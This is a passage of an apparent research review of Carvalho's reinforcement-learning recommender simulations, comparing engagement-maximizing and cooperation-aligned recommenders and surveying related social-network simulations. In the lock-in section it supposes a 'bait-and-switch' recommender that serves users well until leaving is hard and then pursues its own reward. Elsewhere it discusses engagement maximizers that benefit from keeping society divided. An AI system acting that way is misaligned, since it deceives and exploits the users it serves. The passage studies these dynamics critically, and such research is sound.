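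Carvalho chose PPO over Q-learning, the method used in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. Q-learning estimates a separate value for each possible action, and in Carvalho's simulation the number of possible actions grows with the number of users. His first attempts with Q-learning quickly ran into this problem, even on very small graphs.

Carvalho also made the task harder in stages. At first, the recommender acted on a fixed network and switched users between cooperation and defection. He then added rewiring to the simulation, and finally restricted the recommender to suggesting neighbors. The final recommender can change whom people meet, what they earn and whom they might copy, but it can't change anyone's strategy directly.

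### The two rewards

The engagement maximizer's reward is the total number of rewiring requests in an episode. The aligned recommender's reward depends on the final share of cooperators, c:

reward = 2 × (c − 0.5)

This is 1 if everyone cooperates, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. The recommender is "aligned" by definition, since Carvalho also uses the share of cooperators to measure social good.

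Total payoff would be another natural measure, and Carvalho notes that it is highest when everyone cooperates. In a mixed society, though, total payoff also depends on how many ties the cooperators have. Each of a cooperator's ties adds 1 to the total, because the other user gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If five of ten users cooperate and have six ties each, the total is 30. If they have two ties each, the total is only 10, but the aligned recommender gets the same reward because the share of cooperators is the same.

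Users ask for a new neighbor only when they are tied to a defector, so the engagement maximizer has an incentive to keep some defectors in the population. Carvalho criticizes his own model for this, since real people also look for recommendations for other reasons. However, the requests also stop if everyone defects, because the episode then ends.

Suppose cooperators are spread evenly through the network, so that the share of rewiring updates that produce a request equals the share of defectors. A society that collapses into defection after 2,000 rewiring updates can produce at most 2,000 requests, while one that stays evenly split between cooperators and defectors for 5,000 updates produces about 2,500. The engagement maximizer may therefore get more requests by keeping society divided than by turning everyone into defectors.

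### Training in larger societies

Carvalho trains recommenders in societies of four sizes:

| Users (N) | β | Average number of ties | Time limit (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 8 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 28 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 0.005 | 30 | 30,000 |

He wanted settings in which a random baseline would leave about half the users cooperating, so that the task would be neither trivial nor impossible. In his published runs, choosing at random from all users left only 8% to 33% cooperating, so the task was harder for that rule than he intended. Because β and the number of ties change along with N, differences in results between the four societies can't be attributed to size alone.

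Training was difficult in the larger societies. Episodes with 500 users took several hundred times longer than those in small societies. The summary of the whole network also caused problems. Carvalho originally calculated it by adding up the summaries of all users, so in large networks it was hundreds of times larger than any individual summary. After he replaced the sum with an average, the multilayer perceptron learned to promote cooperation among 100 users.

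Delayed rewards are another likely obstacle. Both main rewards arrive at the end of the episode, and Carvalho uses a discount of γ = 0.99 per request. A reward 50 requests away, roughly the length of a long episode with ten users, keeps 61% of its value, but one 1,000 requests away keeps only 0.004%. Early recommendations in a large society therefore get almost no credit for the final result. Kuaishou's system avoids this by discounting only between sessions.

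Carvalho partly addresses the delay with intermediate rewards. In societies of 100 or more users, the aligned recommender earns an extra 0.1 for each tenth of the population that cooperates beyond the first half. In a society of 100, reaching 60 cooperators earns 0.1, and reaching 100 earns 0.5 in total. He also rewards the engagement maximizer the first time it reaches certain numbers of rewiring requests in an episode.

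Even so, the engagement maximizer learned less smoothly than the aligned recommender at every size. Carvalho's untested explanation is that the inputs omit the number of requests so far but include everyone's strategy, which indicates how close the aligned recommender is to its goal. Because training was unreliable in large societies, he also took recommenders trained in small societies and ran them in larger ones. The same network scores each user, so it can run in a society of any size, but a policy trained among ten users has never encountered the dynamics of a society of hundreds.

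## What the trained and competing recommenders did

To judge his trained recommenders, Carvalho first ran eleven baselines in the same societies, 1,000 times each. Nine are fixed rules that recommend a user from one of three groups (defectors, cooperators or everyone), choosing the user with the fewest ties, the one with the most ties or one at random. The other two have no recommender. Under the local rule, a user rewires to a neighbor of the neighbor it drops, and under the null rule, every tie stays as it is.

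### Fixed rules in a society of 500

| Rule | Final share of cooperators | Requests | Steps | Requests per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewiring | 1.6% | 21,665 | 28,113 | 0.77 |
| Local rule | 59.6% | 22,505 | 76,570 | 0.29 |
| Defectors, fewest ties | 1.4% | 21,624 | 28,018 | 0.77 |
| Defectors, random | 1.8% | 21,502 | 28,176 | 0.76 |
| Defectors, most ties | 38.8% | 13,519 | 29,238 | 0.46 |
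| Anyone, fewest ties | 1.5% | 21,612 | 28,153 | 0.77 |
| Anyone, random | 13.7% | 18,475 | 29,968 | 0.62 |
| Anyone, most ties | 44.0% | 11,805 | 29,550 | 0.40 |
| Cooperators, fewest ties | 49.9% | 10,936 | 30,000 | 0.36 |
| Cooperators, random | 51.8% | 10,601 | 30,000 | 0.35 |
| Cooperators, most ties | 64.7% | 8,552 | 29,557 | 0.29 |

Among the nine recommending rules, those that left more users cooperating tended to draw fewer requests. Recommending random defectors left 1.8% of users cooperating and drew 21,502 requests, while recommending the best-connected cooperators left 64.7% cooperating and drew 8,552. The local rule left 59.6% cooperating and drew the most requests in total, but its runs lasted more than twice as long as the others. Per step, it drew about as few requests as the rule that left the most users cooperating.

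The null rule drew 0.77 requests per step, as many as any rule that recommends defectors. Users make a request whenever they want to drop a defector, and without rewiring, the society fills with defectors through copying alone. At this size, a recommender rewarded for requests would therefore gain nothing by recommending defectors instead of doing nothing. On a real platform, users would soon leave a feed that never responded to them.

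The rates are useful for comparing rules but are not exact. Carvalho set W = 1, so only about half of all updates should be rewiring updates, and a rate above 0.5 is impossible if every update counts as a step. The step counts probably leave out some updates.

Cooperation depended on the popularity of the recommended users as well as their strategy. Recommending the best-connected defectors left 38.8% of users cooperating, against 1.8% for random defectors. It also made the number of ties per user far more unequal, with a variance of about 5,350 instead of 42. The payoffs may explain why this helped cooperators. A popular cooperator's payoff rises by 2 when a defecting neighbor starts cooperating, which makes others more likely to copy it, whereas a popular defector's payoff falls by 2 when a cooperating neighbor starts defecting. Carvalho did not test this explanation, and in a society of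 30, recommending popular defectors left no cooperators.

Two of the rules that recommend cooperators averaged exactly 30,000 steps, the time limit, so none of their runs had finished. If the runs began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, as in Santos and colleagues' model, these rules mainly kept the initial balance. Their results of 49.9% and 51.8% were recorded before either side had won, and either might have won later.

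### Where training helped and where it failed

For each goal, the next table compares the best trained recommender with the best fixed rule, counting the two baselines as fixed rules. The last column also gives the share of cooperators that remained under the engagement maximizer.

| Users | Cooperators, best fixed rule | Cooperators, best aligned recommender | Requests, best fixed rule | Requests, best engagement maximizer |
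|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.7% | 63.7% | 47.5 | 50.4 (15% cooperators) |
| 30 | 71.5% | 73.9% | 530 | 577 (51%) |
| 100 | 89.1% | 88.7% | 4,118 | 5,050 (3%) |
| 500 | 64.7% | 68.2% | 22,505 | No result |

In all three societies where Carvalho reports results for both recommenders, the engagement maximizer left fewer cooperators than the aligned recommender. He concludes that engagement maximizers generally lead to worse outcomes, though not always to bad ones.

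The gains over the fixed rules are less certain. In a society of ten, nearly every run ends with either everyone or no one cooperating, so an average over 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The aligned recommender's two-point lead could easily be due to chance, and so could its lead among 30 users. Its 3.5-point lead among 500 users looks real, given the spread between runs that Carvalho reports. The clearest gain is among 100 users, where the trained recommender drew 23% more requests than the best fixed rule.

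That recommender had trained in a society of ten. The best aligned recommender in a society of ten had trained in one of 30, and the best aligned in a society of 500 had trained in one of 100. Carvalho's explanation is that policies learn faster in small societies, which makes up for the differences in how larger societies behave.

Direct training in large societies mostly failed. Among 100 users, the multilayer perceptron rewarded for requests drew only 3,331, fewer than random recommendations did. Carvalho could not get the graph attention network, which uses the ties between users, to converge in societies of 100 or 500. It converged in the society of 30, but when trained to maximize engagement it drew only 329 requests, compared with 577 for the multilayer perceptron. His learning curves average only the three best training runs for each configuration, so they make training look more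 reliable than it was.

The engagement maximizer may therefore have done poorly because requests are hard to increase in that society, or only because the training didn't work. The missing result for 500 users matters most, because the claim that requests and cooperation conflict at that size rests entirely on fixed rules.

### An engagement maximizer that recommended cooperators

The exception Carvalho found in a society of 30 makes sense because total requests depend on how long the society lasts as well as on the request rate. Without rewiring, users made 0.64 requests per step, but the society collapsed into defection after 474 steps on average, for a total of 304 requests. The best engagement maximizer drew only 0.38 requests per step, but its runs lasted 1,510 steps, for a total of 577. It kept the society going by recommending cooperators 90% of the time.

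The recommender prolonged the competition between cooperators and defectors, but either side could win. On average, 50.6% of users were cooperating at the end of a run. The standard deviation between runs was 0.487, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a share with this average, so most runs must have ended with nearly everyone cooperating or nearly everyone defecting. The average run lasted half the time limit of 3,000 steps, so at least about half of the runs must have ended early because all users were doing the same thing.

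Carvalho also ran this recommender among 100 users, where it left 89.0% of them cooperating and drew only 1,859 requests, the fewest of any rule or recommender he tried at that size. It again recommended mostly well-connected cooperators. Among 30 users this had delayed the end of the run, but among 100 it led to widespread cooperation, and cooperators tied only to each other have no reason to make requests. A platform that tested this engagement-trained recommender only in the small society would have misjudged its effects on both engagement and cooperation in the larger one.

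### Whether requests measure engagement

Carvalho acknowledges that his simulated users ask for a new tie only to escape a defector. None of them are in a good mood and looking for more of what they already like, as a person opening a music app might be, so the conflict between engagement and cooperation comes partly from the simulation's design.

He replies first that people could be said to explore because something is lacking where they are, so a recommender that maximizes exploration would have to promote dissatisfaction in real life too. His second reply is that, because runs end at convergence, the recommender should favor whatever delays convergence, which need not be defection. As evidence, he cites the engagement maximizer that recommended cooperators among 30 users.

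The second reply is right about the simulation, but the result then depends on a rule about when the program stops. If the program kept running after everyone had defected, users in the society of 30 without rewiring would keep asking for new ties until the limit of 3,000 steps. Even at the earlier rate of 0.64 per step, they would make about 1,900 requests, more than three times what the best engagement maximizer achieved. The best policy for engagement would then be to let cooperation collapse as fast as possible.

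Because of the stopping rule, the recommender loses all future requests when a run ends in defection, roughly as a platform loses future use when its users leave. Rewarding requests over a whole run is therefore closer to rewarding retention than rewarding requests per step would be. But a run also ends when everyone cooperates, so the recommender loses just as much by solving its users' problem. In this respect it is more like a dating app, which loses users when they find a partner, than a news feed or a video service.

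### Matching like with like

Before training any recommenders, Carvalho compared five rules at different speeds of rewiring. One, which he calls FAIR, recommends random cooperators to cooperators and random defectors to defectors. He expected it to promote cooperation better than recommending cooperators to everyone, because a defector looking for someone to exploit would be recommended only other defectors.

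It did worse even than random recommendations. Ranked by how quickly the society moved towards cooperation as rewiring sped up, the order from best to worst was:

1. random cooperators for everyone
2. random users
3. like with like
4. the local rule
5. random defectors for everyone

Carvalho suspects that matching users with others like them separates cooperators from defectors. Users can copy only their neighbors, so a defector whose neighbors all defect has no cooperator to copy, even if cooperators elsewhere are doing well. Random recommendations keep some ties between the groups. Under this explanation, a punishment that would deter someone who reasons about consequences doesn't deter users who only imitate.

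He has not tested it, but he suggests using a standard method to find tightly connected communities in the network, then checking whether each contains mostly one type of user. Even if he is right, the result depends on how users learn. Defectors who could see successful cooperators outside their neighborhood might start cooperating despite the separation.

### Competing recommenders in a society of 1,000

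Carvalho's other experiments give one recommender a monopoly. He acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since people can stop using a recommender that is bad enough. He therefore gave each user in a society of 1,000 their own recommender and let them switch. Occasionally, a user looks at a random neighbor and may copy that neighbor's recommender. The Fermi rule sets the probability, as it does for copying strategies, but with β = 0.05 instead of 0.005, because at the lower value the choice of recommender had almost no effect. If the neighbor earns 10 more, the probability of copying is 0.62, compared with 0.51 at β = 0.005. Each recommender can suggest only its own users, but people still play the game with all their neighbors.

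The recommenders in the main contests were untrained because Carvalho lacked the computing power to train them at this size. He used the highest-scoring fixed rules instead. A rule that recommends random cooperators stands in for the aligned recommender, and one that recommends random users stands in for the engagement maximizer. He had also tried a recommender trained among ten users to draw requests, but among 1,000 users it drew 27,284, the fewest of anything he tested at that size. A recommender trained for cooperation drew 36,237.

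At the start of each contest, 90% of users used the same recommender or the local rule. In the contest with many rivals, the other 10% used random cooperators, random defectors, random users or like with like. Contest results are averages over 30 runs, and results for single recommenders are averages over 100.

| Recommenders | Final share of cooperators | Requests | Steps | Requests per step | Final share of users with the initial majority's recommender |
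|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement maximizer alone | 0.06 | 71,487 | 99,819 | 0.72 | – |
| Engagement maximizer against local majority | 0.00 | 39,301 | 59,731 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Local rule alone | 0.00 | 33,934 | 53,428 | 0.64 | – |
| Many rivals against local majority | 0.43 | 277,428 | 684,760 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Aligned against local majority | 0.36 | 225,245 | 544,231 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Aligned against engagement majority | 0.47 | 417,636 | 989,540 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
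| Aligned recommender alone | 0.52 | 34,542 | 100,000 | 0.35 | – |

Carvalho concludes that competition generally makes this society better off than a monopoly of engagement maximizers. This held in every contest where some users had a recommender that suggests cooperators. In the one contest without such a recommender, nobody cooperated at the end, slightly worse than the 6% under the engagement monopoly. Competition therefore helped by letting a good recommender spread. The aligned monopoly had more cooperators than any mixed society, so competition would not have helped a society that already had a good recommender.

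The aligned recommender grew from 10% of users to 57% against the local rule and to 56% against the engagement maximizer. If users had copied recommenders without regard to payoffs, its expected share would have stayed at 10%, and chance could not plausibly produce such an increase over 30 runs. The engagement maximizer went from 10% to about 7%, a change small enough to be due to chance. According to a caption in the thesis, users adopted both recommenders over the local rule, but the results support this only for the aligned recommender.

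Users adopted the recommender for their own gain, since both cooperators and defectors earn more from a tie to a cooperator. It can therefore spread by helping defectors find people to exploit, so its popularity is weak evidence that it is good for society. Helping defectors in this way may be one reason cooperation stayed well short of complete, although Carvalho does not examine which users adopted the recommender.

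The advantage also depended on how often users rewired ties and how often they reconsidered their recommender. Carvalho varied both rates in a broader set of contests, and the local rule lost its majority only within a limited range of them. Even there, the rule that recommends random cooperators usually shared the lead with the local rule instead of replacing it. He describes these results as "not crystal clear" because the system is so chaotic, and the effects of competition were even less clear among 500 users.

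Differences in run length make the main comparison less secure. The stated time limit was 100,000 steps, but the contest between the aligned recommender and the engagement majority lasted 989,540 steps on average. The contests must have had a higher limit, so their request totals can't be compared with those of the monopolies. The aligned monopoly's 0.52 comes from runs that all stopped at 100,000 steps, and cooperation might have risen or collapsed if they had continued as long as the contests did.

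The other odd result came from the local rule, which left 60% of users cooperating in a society of 500 and none in a society of 1,000, even though the number of ties per user and the value of β for strategies were the same. More time for defection to spread can't explain the difference, because the larger society collapsed after about 53 steps per user, while the smaller one still had a cooperating majority after 153.

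The result for 500 users is probably the unusual one. The local rule did worse than random recommendations among 10, 30 and 1,000 users, which is consistent with Carvalho's ranking of the five rules. It did better only among 100 and 500, and both times its average run was longer than the stated limit. Those two results may come from different settings. Whatever the cause, the local rule that the aligned recommender beat leads to total defection at that size.

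### What users compete for

In this simulation, users copy the recommenders of neighbors with higher payoffs, so competition rewards recommenders that raise payoffs. On a real platform, people may spend more time on a service without being better off. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2023) analyzes platforms that can sacrifice quality to capture attention. A more addictive service gives people less benefit from joining but makes each extra minute more tempting once they have joined. When attention is scarce, more competition can lower quality, because each platform becomes more addictive to take time from its rivals. Limiting how long people can use a platform may then improve both its quality and their welfare.

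*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) considers a rival to Instagram that switches to extremely addictive content, which makes its sessions longer but leads fewer people to start new ones. Although the rival is now worse for its users and worse at attracting them, Instagram may respond by showing fewer ads, and may give up so much profit this way that people use Instagram more than before.

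Carvalho's users also know exactly how much their neighbors earn, whereas real users often have to try a recommendation to find out whether it was any good. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, study this problem in a market where a software agent compares recommendations from several platforms on the user's behalf. Each platform can exaggerate the value of an item. If the true value is r, between 0 and 1, the platform reports

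reported value = r + λ(1 − r)

where λ is the amount of exaggeration. At λ = 0 the report is true, and at λ = 1 every item looks perfect. If the agent takes reports at face value, all platforms choosing λ = 1 is an equilibrium. The agent then can't tell the items apart and picks at random, so access to more platforms may leave the user worse off than staying with one good platform.

The agent can protect the user by recording how much each platform has exaggerated and subtracting that amount from later reports. But it learns only about the item the user consumes. Suppose a user leaves a platform worth 0.5 for a market of 20 platforms that all claim to be perfect. One is worth 1, the old one is still worth 0.5 and the other 18 are worthless. Zheng and colleagues prove that in such a market, the user's average value over the first ten choices is at most 0.15. The number of interactions needed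 to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In their experiment based on Amazon data, the records helped correct the exaggerations, but average utility stayed below that of the original platform.

### Lock-in and the predicted bait-and-switch

A recommender that faces competition could learn to treat users well only until leaving becomes hard. Carvalho predicts this "bait-and-switch", in which the recommender serves users well enough to spread and then puts its own reward first. His contests couldn't produce this behavior because their recommenders follow fixed rules. He says the future work that excites him most is training recommenders under competition.

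In his table, the aligned recommender drew 0.35 requests per step when it had a monopoly, and random recommendations drew 0.72. A recommender that won over the population by suggesting cooperators and then switched to suggesting random users could therefore roughly double its requests. To learn when to switch, it would need some indication of how many people use it, which the inputs to Carvalho's trained recommenders don't include. Users would also need a reason to stay, which exclusive recommenders provide because a rival with only a few users can suggest only those few.

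*Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) shows that data can also let a platform keep its users without offering them the best algorithm. In its model, two platforms each choose a learning algorithm, and users then choose a platform. The more users a platform has, the more it learns about what to recommend. Suppose the best algorithm is worth 10 to each user when 1,000 people supply data, but only 4 to someone who uses it alone. If all 1,000 people are on one platform, anyone who leaves can get at most 4 on the other. The first platform can therefore keep all its users with an algorithm worth anything from 4 to 10 to each of them.

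Sharing the data between platforms removes this advantage, but each user would then prefer that others try the unfamiliar items the platforms need to learn about. A platform that asks its users to explore as much as would be best for everyone can lose them to a rival that lets them benefit from other people's exploring. Jagadeesan and colleagues construct cases with shared data in which every symmetric equilibrium falls short of the best outcome.

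Risco and Lleonart-Anguix (2024), in *Feed for Good*, are more optimistic about opening platforms up. In their model, people enjoy reading posts they agree with, but they also want to learn something that will help them make a decision, such as whether to get vaccinated. Their enjoyment determines how long they scroll, so a monopoly that maximizes engagement shows them posts from the people most like them. As the platform grows, it can find closer matches, until users learn almost nothing from the feed but stay because their friends are there.

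Under horizontal interoperability, people on one platform could see posts from friends on another, so joining a smaller platform would not cut them off. Platforms would then compete mainly on their algorithms. If one platform's feed was worse for users than it could be, a rival could attract those users with a better one. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix argue that this would force platforms to adopt the feed that is best for users, though platforms would have to share data about people's interactions, which would create privacy risks.

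The argument holds only if people think further ahead when they choose a platform than when they scroll. In the model, they value learning when choosing a platform but ignore it when deciding whether to read another post. If people also chose platforms for immediate enjoyment, competition would favor the same agreeable feeds as before, or the addictive ones in Ichihashi and Kim's model.

Some advocates want people to be able to choose an algorithm separately from a network. Reviglio (2025), in *Making Media Pluralism Work in the Age of Algorithms*, describes a call by more than 60 civil-society organizations and academics for a market of feeds run by third parties. Szymielewicz (2026), in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, explains how European law could open social media to competing public-interest algorithms, but expects platforms to resist and regulators and courts to be cautious. Bluesky, a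 social network, already lets people use feeds built by outside developers and keep their account and contacts when they switch feeds. Unlike Carvalho's exclusive recommenders, these feeds can draw on the same public posts, so an unpopular feed need not have fewer posts to choose from. This makes it easier for users to leave a feed that pulls a bait-and-switch.

The right to switch feeds is of limited use if the alternatives are poor. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. According to iSchools, an association of university information schools, platforms typically offer only a chronological feed as the alternative, and users often tire of it and return to the default. One possible explanation comes from Risco and Lleonart-Anguix's model, in which many people on a large platform may prefer the engagement feed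 because they enjoy it more, even though a chronological feed teaches them more.

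## Other simulations of recommendation on social networks

In Carvalho's simulation, users change their strategies and ties, but they hold no opinions, post nothing and can't leave. Other researchers let different things change in their simulations, which determines the side-effects each simulation can reveal. Their recommenders range from fixed sorting rules to policies trained on return visits.

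### What changes and what stays fixed

*T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff et al., 2021) reviews 15 earlier simulations of recommenders, online sharing and opinion change, 12 of them built independently. Several examined filter bubbles, in which a recommender keeps showing people more of what they have already seen, but each study defined and measured them differently. When two such studies disagree, the cause could be the recommender, the assumptions about users, the measure or a programming error.

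T-RECS is an open-source package for simulating recommender systems. It divides a simulation into users, items, a recommender and measurements, so a researcher can change one part, keep the rest and compare the results. In each round, the recommender estimates how much each user would like each item and shows the items with the highest estimates. Users choose according to their actual preferences, and the recommender updates its estimates. The researcher decides whether preferences stay fixed or respond to what users consume, and whether creators adapt their work to users' responses. The package stores actual and estimated preferences separately, so a researcher can tell a change in a user's preferences from an error in the estimate.

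Lucherini and colleagues rebuilt Chaney and colleagues' simulation from its published description, without the original code, and ran each recommendation method 400 times. The exact figures differed, but repeated retraining again made users more alike than training once did. Because the rebuild was independent, this result is unlikely to come from a programming error. It could still come from the assumptions about users, which the rebuild copied.

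### Changing opinions and ties

Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2023), in *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, simulated political Twitter in France and let both opinions and ties change. Each user has an opinion between −1 and 1, with the two ends joined to form a circle, because the real accounts' retweets arranged the political camps in a ring. Users are most likely to share posts by authors with similar opinions. After sharing a post, a user's opinion changes by the rule

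new opinion = old opinion + λ × (author's opinion − old opinion)

where λ, fitted separately for each user, measures how easily others influence them. With λ = 0.1, a user at 0.2 who shares a post by an author at 0.4 moves to 0.22.

Each user also has a disagreement score for every account they follow, which changes daily:

new score = γ × (old score + posts read × difference in opinion)

When the score exceeds a threshold, the user unfollows the account and follows a random contact of a contact, similar to Carvalho's local rule. Tests on artificial networks used a γ of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5. With these values, a user who reads one post a day from someone 0.1 away unfollows that person on the eighth day, but never unfollows someone 0.05 away.

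The recommender orders the posts from accounts that a user follows. Three versions rank posts by the predicted probability that the user will share them. The first uses data on negativity, such as how often the user has shared negative posts. The second uses data on popularity and on how often the user has shared posts by the same author. The third uses both kinds of data. A fourth version is chronological. Simulated users are more likely to stop and read negative posts, to a degree estimated from real tweets.

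Chavalarias and his coauthors fitted most of the model to tweets from autumn 2021. After 30 simulated days, over 75% of opinions were within 0.05 of the measured ones, and forecasts for the next month were about as accurate. However, many opinions barely move in a month, which makes them easy to predict. Among opinions that moved by more than 0.05, over 60% had an error below 25%.

In a one-month simulation on the real network, the feed that used only negativity data showed users 26% more negative content on average than the chronological feed did. This feed and the two with popularity data all had the goal of raising shares, but only the two with popularity data increased ideological division between clusters of users. The side-effects therefore depended on the recommender's inputs as well as its reward.

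Chavalarias and colleagues also stress that some users saw over 300% more negative content than the accounts they followed had posted. However, engagement ranking seems to explain little of these extreme cases. With the chronological feed, 3.1% of users had feeds more than 3.5 times as negative as the posts available to them, compared with between 2.6% and 3.6% of users with the other three feeds.

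The researchers then simulated 25,000 users on an artificial network for two months. With engagement ranking, accounts that posted only negative content were more than twice as common among the most popular 1% as among all users. The chronological feed also over-represented negative accounts, because users read and shared their posts more. In the model, these harms arise from technology and user behavior together, although the paper attributes them only to technology. Ranking by predicted shares amplifies negativity whenever users have any preference for reading negative posts.

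### Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning

These feeds rank posts by the next share and do not plan ahead. *Breaking Filter Bubble* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning to counteract a recommender's side-effects. The researchers used data from Gowalla, a location-sharing service, and Yelp, a review site, to build a graph in which edges join users to the items they have used. The graph had dense clusters with few edges between them, and the researchers treated isolated clusters as bubbles.

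One simulation repeatedly collects users' choices, retrains the recommender and shows new items. A separate policy adds a few recommendations that connect different clusters of users and items. This policy reduced the number or size of isolated clusters, while recommendations stayed about as accurate or improved. The new links join users to items, so users still never interact with each other. It is also unclear how much users gain from these links, since a cluster on a review site may just correspond to a city, and people in Phoenix lose little by not seeing restaurants in Pittsburgh.

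Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *KuaiSim*, built a simulator in which researchers can train recommenders on return visits. Its data come from 27,077 users of Kuaishou and include videos that the app showed at random, which reduces the influence of the app's own ranking. One part of the simulator predicts clicks, likes and other responses. Another gives each user a limited amount of patience, which runs out faster when recommendations are poor. A third decides when the user returns, based on

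daily chance of returning = general tendency + personal tendency + λ × immediate reward

If this chance is 0.25, the user returns after four days on average, ignoring the simulator's ten-day limit.

In the simulator, the average return time was 3.573 days with an automated search for ranking weights, 3.556 days with a general reinforcement learning method and 3.481 days with Cai and colleagues' retention method. The retention method's average was 2.6% lower than the automated search's. Some researchers worked on both the simulator and the retention method, so this isn't an independent test.

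The simulator predicted clicks better than four rivals, scoring 0.723 against their 0.673 to 0.693, where 0.5 is guessing. This doesn't validate the return-time formula, because Zhao and colleagues tuned its general tendency to match the overall distribution of return times. The formula assumes that people come back sooner when they respond well to recommendations, but researchers would need to test this link between satisfaction and retention. The simulator is therefore more useful for comparing training methods than for finding out how retention training affects people. It also has no measure of user tampering, and its users have no social ties.

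### Networks that grow with the recommender

Koley and Digrajkar (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, simulated a network that forms while people use it. Their main experiments have 100 users, each with a list of tastes across 30 topics. When one user discovers another through a post, the chance of following them is

1/(1 + exp(1 − 2 × similarity − earlier engagement))

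Without earlier engagement, this is 0.69 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.31 for a similarity of 0.1. Posts close to a user's tastes raise the user's satisfaction, and other posts lower it. The simulation counts users as lost when their satisfaction falls below 0.2.

The recommender is a graph attention network, like one of Carvalho's. It learns to predict which users will interact with which posts, and the researchers retrain it every five steps because the social network keeps changing. They measure retention but don't reward the recommender for it.

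The main finding is that transitivity, the tendency of two people with a common contact to be connected themselves, was lower when recommendations started later. It was 0.27 when they started at step 10 and 0.24 when they started at step 40. (The paper's abstract has this effect the wrong way round.) Content was 9% more diverse with the late start, while engagement differed by less than 8%. Koley and Digrajkar attribute 58% of the effect to the early network. If people have time to form ties between groups on their own, many of those ties survive once recommendations begin.

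This effect shrank from 10% with 100 users to 6% with 5,000. It was 5% with 10,000 users, but that result came from only three runs and was not statistically significant. The effect also fell to 7% in a preliminary test in which posting rates varied more realistically between users.

Koley and Digrajkar tuned the model to Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, so its close fit to Mastodon is weak evidence of its accuracy. For Bluesky, the model's errors were 3–6% on eight measures, including clustering and retention. In a harder test, they fitted the model to Bluesky data from the first half of 2024 and predicted the second half. The errors were 9.3% for how far content spread, 11.2% for clustering, 12.1% for retention and 14.8% for the average number of steps between users.

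These errors are about as large as the timing effect. The effect could still be real, because both runs in a comparison may be wrong by a similar amount in the same direction. But none of the data tests it, since neither platform randomized when recommendations began. The reported path lengths also call for caution, because the paper's formula for how they grow with network size gives about 8.3 steps for 500 users, while its comparison with Bluesky uses 3.8 for simulated networks of that size. Koley and Digrajkar present the effect as a hypothesis and suggest testing it by randomizing when recommendations begin on new servers.

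### Language models as users

All these simulations represent a post as little more than a set of numbers, so an insult and a polite argument for the same view can have the same effect. A newer type of simulation uses a language model to determine what each user does, based on a description of the user and the text of some posts.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated 500 Americans with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They took traits such as age, income and party from an election survey and had a language model expand them into biographies. At each of 10,000 steps, a random user could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. The feed had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five popular ones from other accounts.

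In five runs, users mostly followed people from their own party. The E–I index, which is the share of ties between parties minus the share within them, averaged −0.84, so about 92% of ties were within a party. The top 10% of users had about 75–80% of all followers. Users with stronger partisan views tended to have slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11), though the correlation was almost zero in one run.

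Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or optimization for engagement. But the base version of their simulation uses a simple form of engagement ranking, because five of the ten posts in each feed are popular posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The version that shows those five posts in chronological order is a better test of their conclusion.

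The next table compares the Gini coefficients of the two versions. A Gini coefficient is 0 when every user or post gets the same amount and close to 1 when one gets everything. Some inequality would arise by chance, so the last column gives the coefficient expected if the same number of follows or reposts fell at random, calculated from the averages of 6.9 followers per user and 1.1 reposts per post.

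| Inequality (Gini coefficient) | Popular posts | Chronological | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Removing the engagement ranking eliminated about half of the inequality that exceeded what chance would produce. But it did not make the network less divided by party, and it strengthened the link between partisanship and influence.

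A chronological feed maximizes no reward, so a reward can't cause the divisions that remain under such a feed. If the simulation is right, a platform that stopped ranking by engagement would spread attention more evenly but would still have a divided network. A reward can still make an existing problem worse, and its contribution is the difference between outcomes with and without it. In Chavalarias and colleagues' simulation, even the chronological feed over-represented negative accounts, so the reward's contribution there is how much it changes that over-representation.

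These simulated users might divide themselves more than real people would, because a language model told to play a Republican or a Democrat may follow fellow partisans more consistently. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns in the base version of the simulation with two other language models, but all three models could share the same stereotypes. Hiding biographies from users who were deciding whom to follow made little difference to the divisions.

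Other changes to the feed helped only modestly. Showing more posts from the other party had little effect. Favoring posts that scored well on empathy and reasoning reduced the share of ties within groups from about 92% to 87% and weakened the advantage of partisan users, but concentrated attention on fewer posts.

Recommendations increased polarization in a simulation by Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*. The simulated users hold opinions between −1 and 1. When a user receives a post, a language model reads it and chooses the user's new stance from 11 options, based on the old stance and how stubborn the user is. One type of recommender adds ties between users before the simulation starts, and another shows each post to extra people without changing the ties. Both select people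 with fixed formulas that use either shared contacts or a mix of network position and similar opinions.

Polarization, measured as the variance of opinions, and the average distance from neutrality were both higher with recommendations, by up to 0.12 out of a maximum of 1. However, both types of recommender also increase the number of people who see each post, so the comparison with no recommendations can't separate the effect of choosing similar people from the effect of reaching more people. A comparison with the same number of random recommendations would separate the two.

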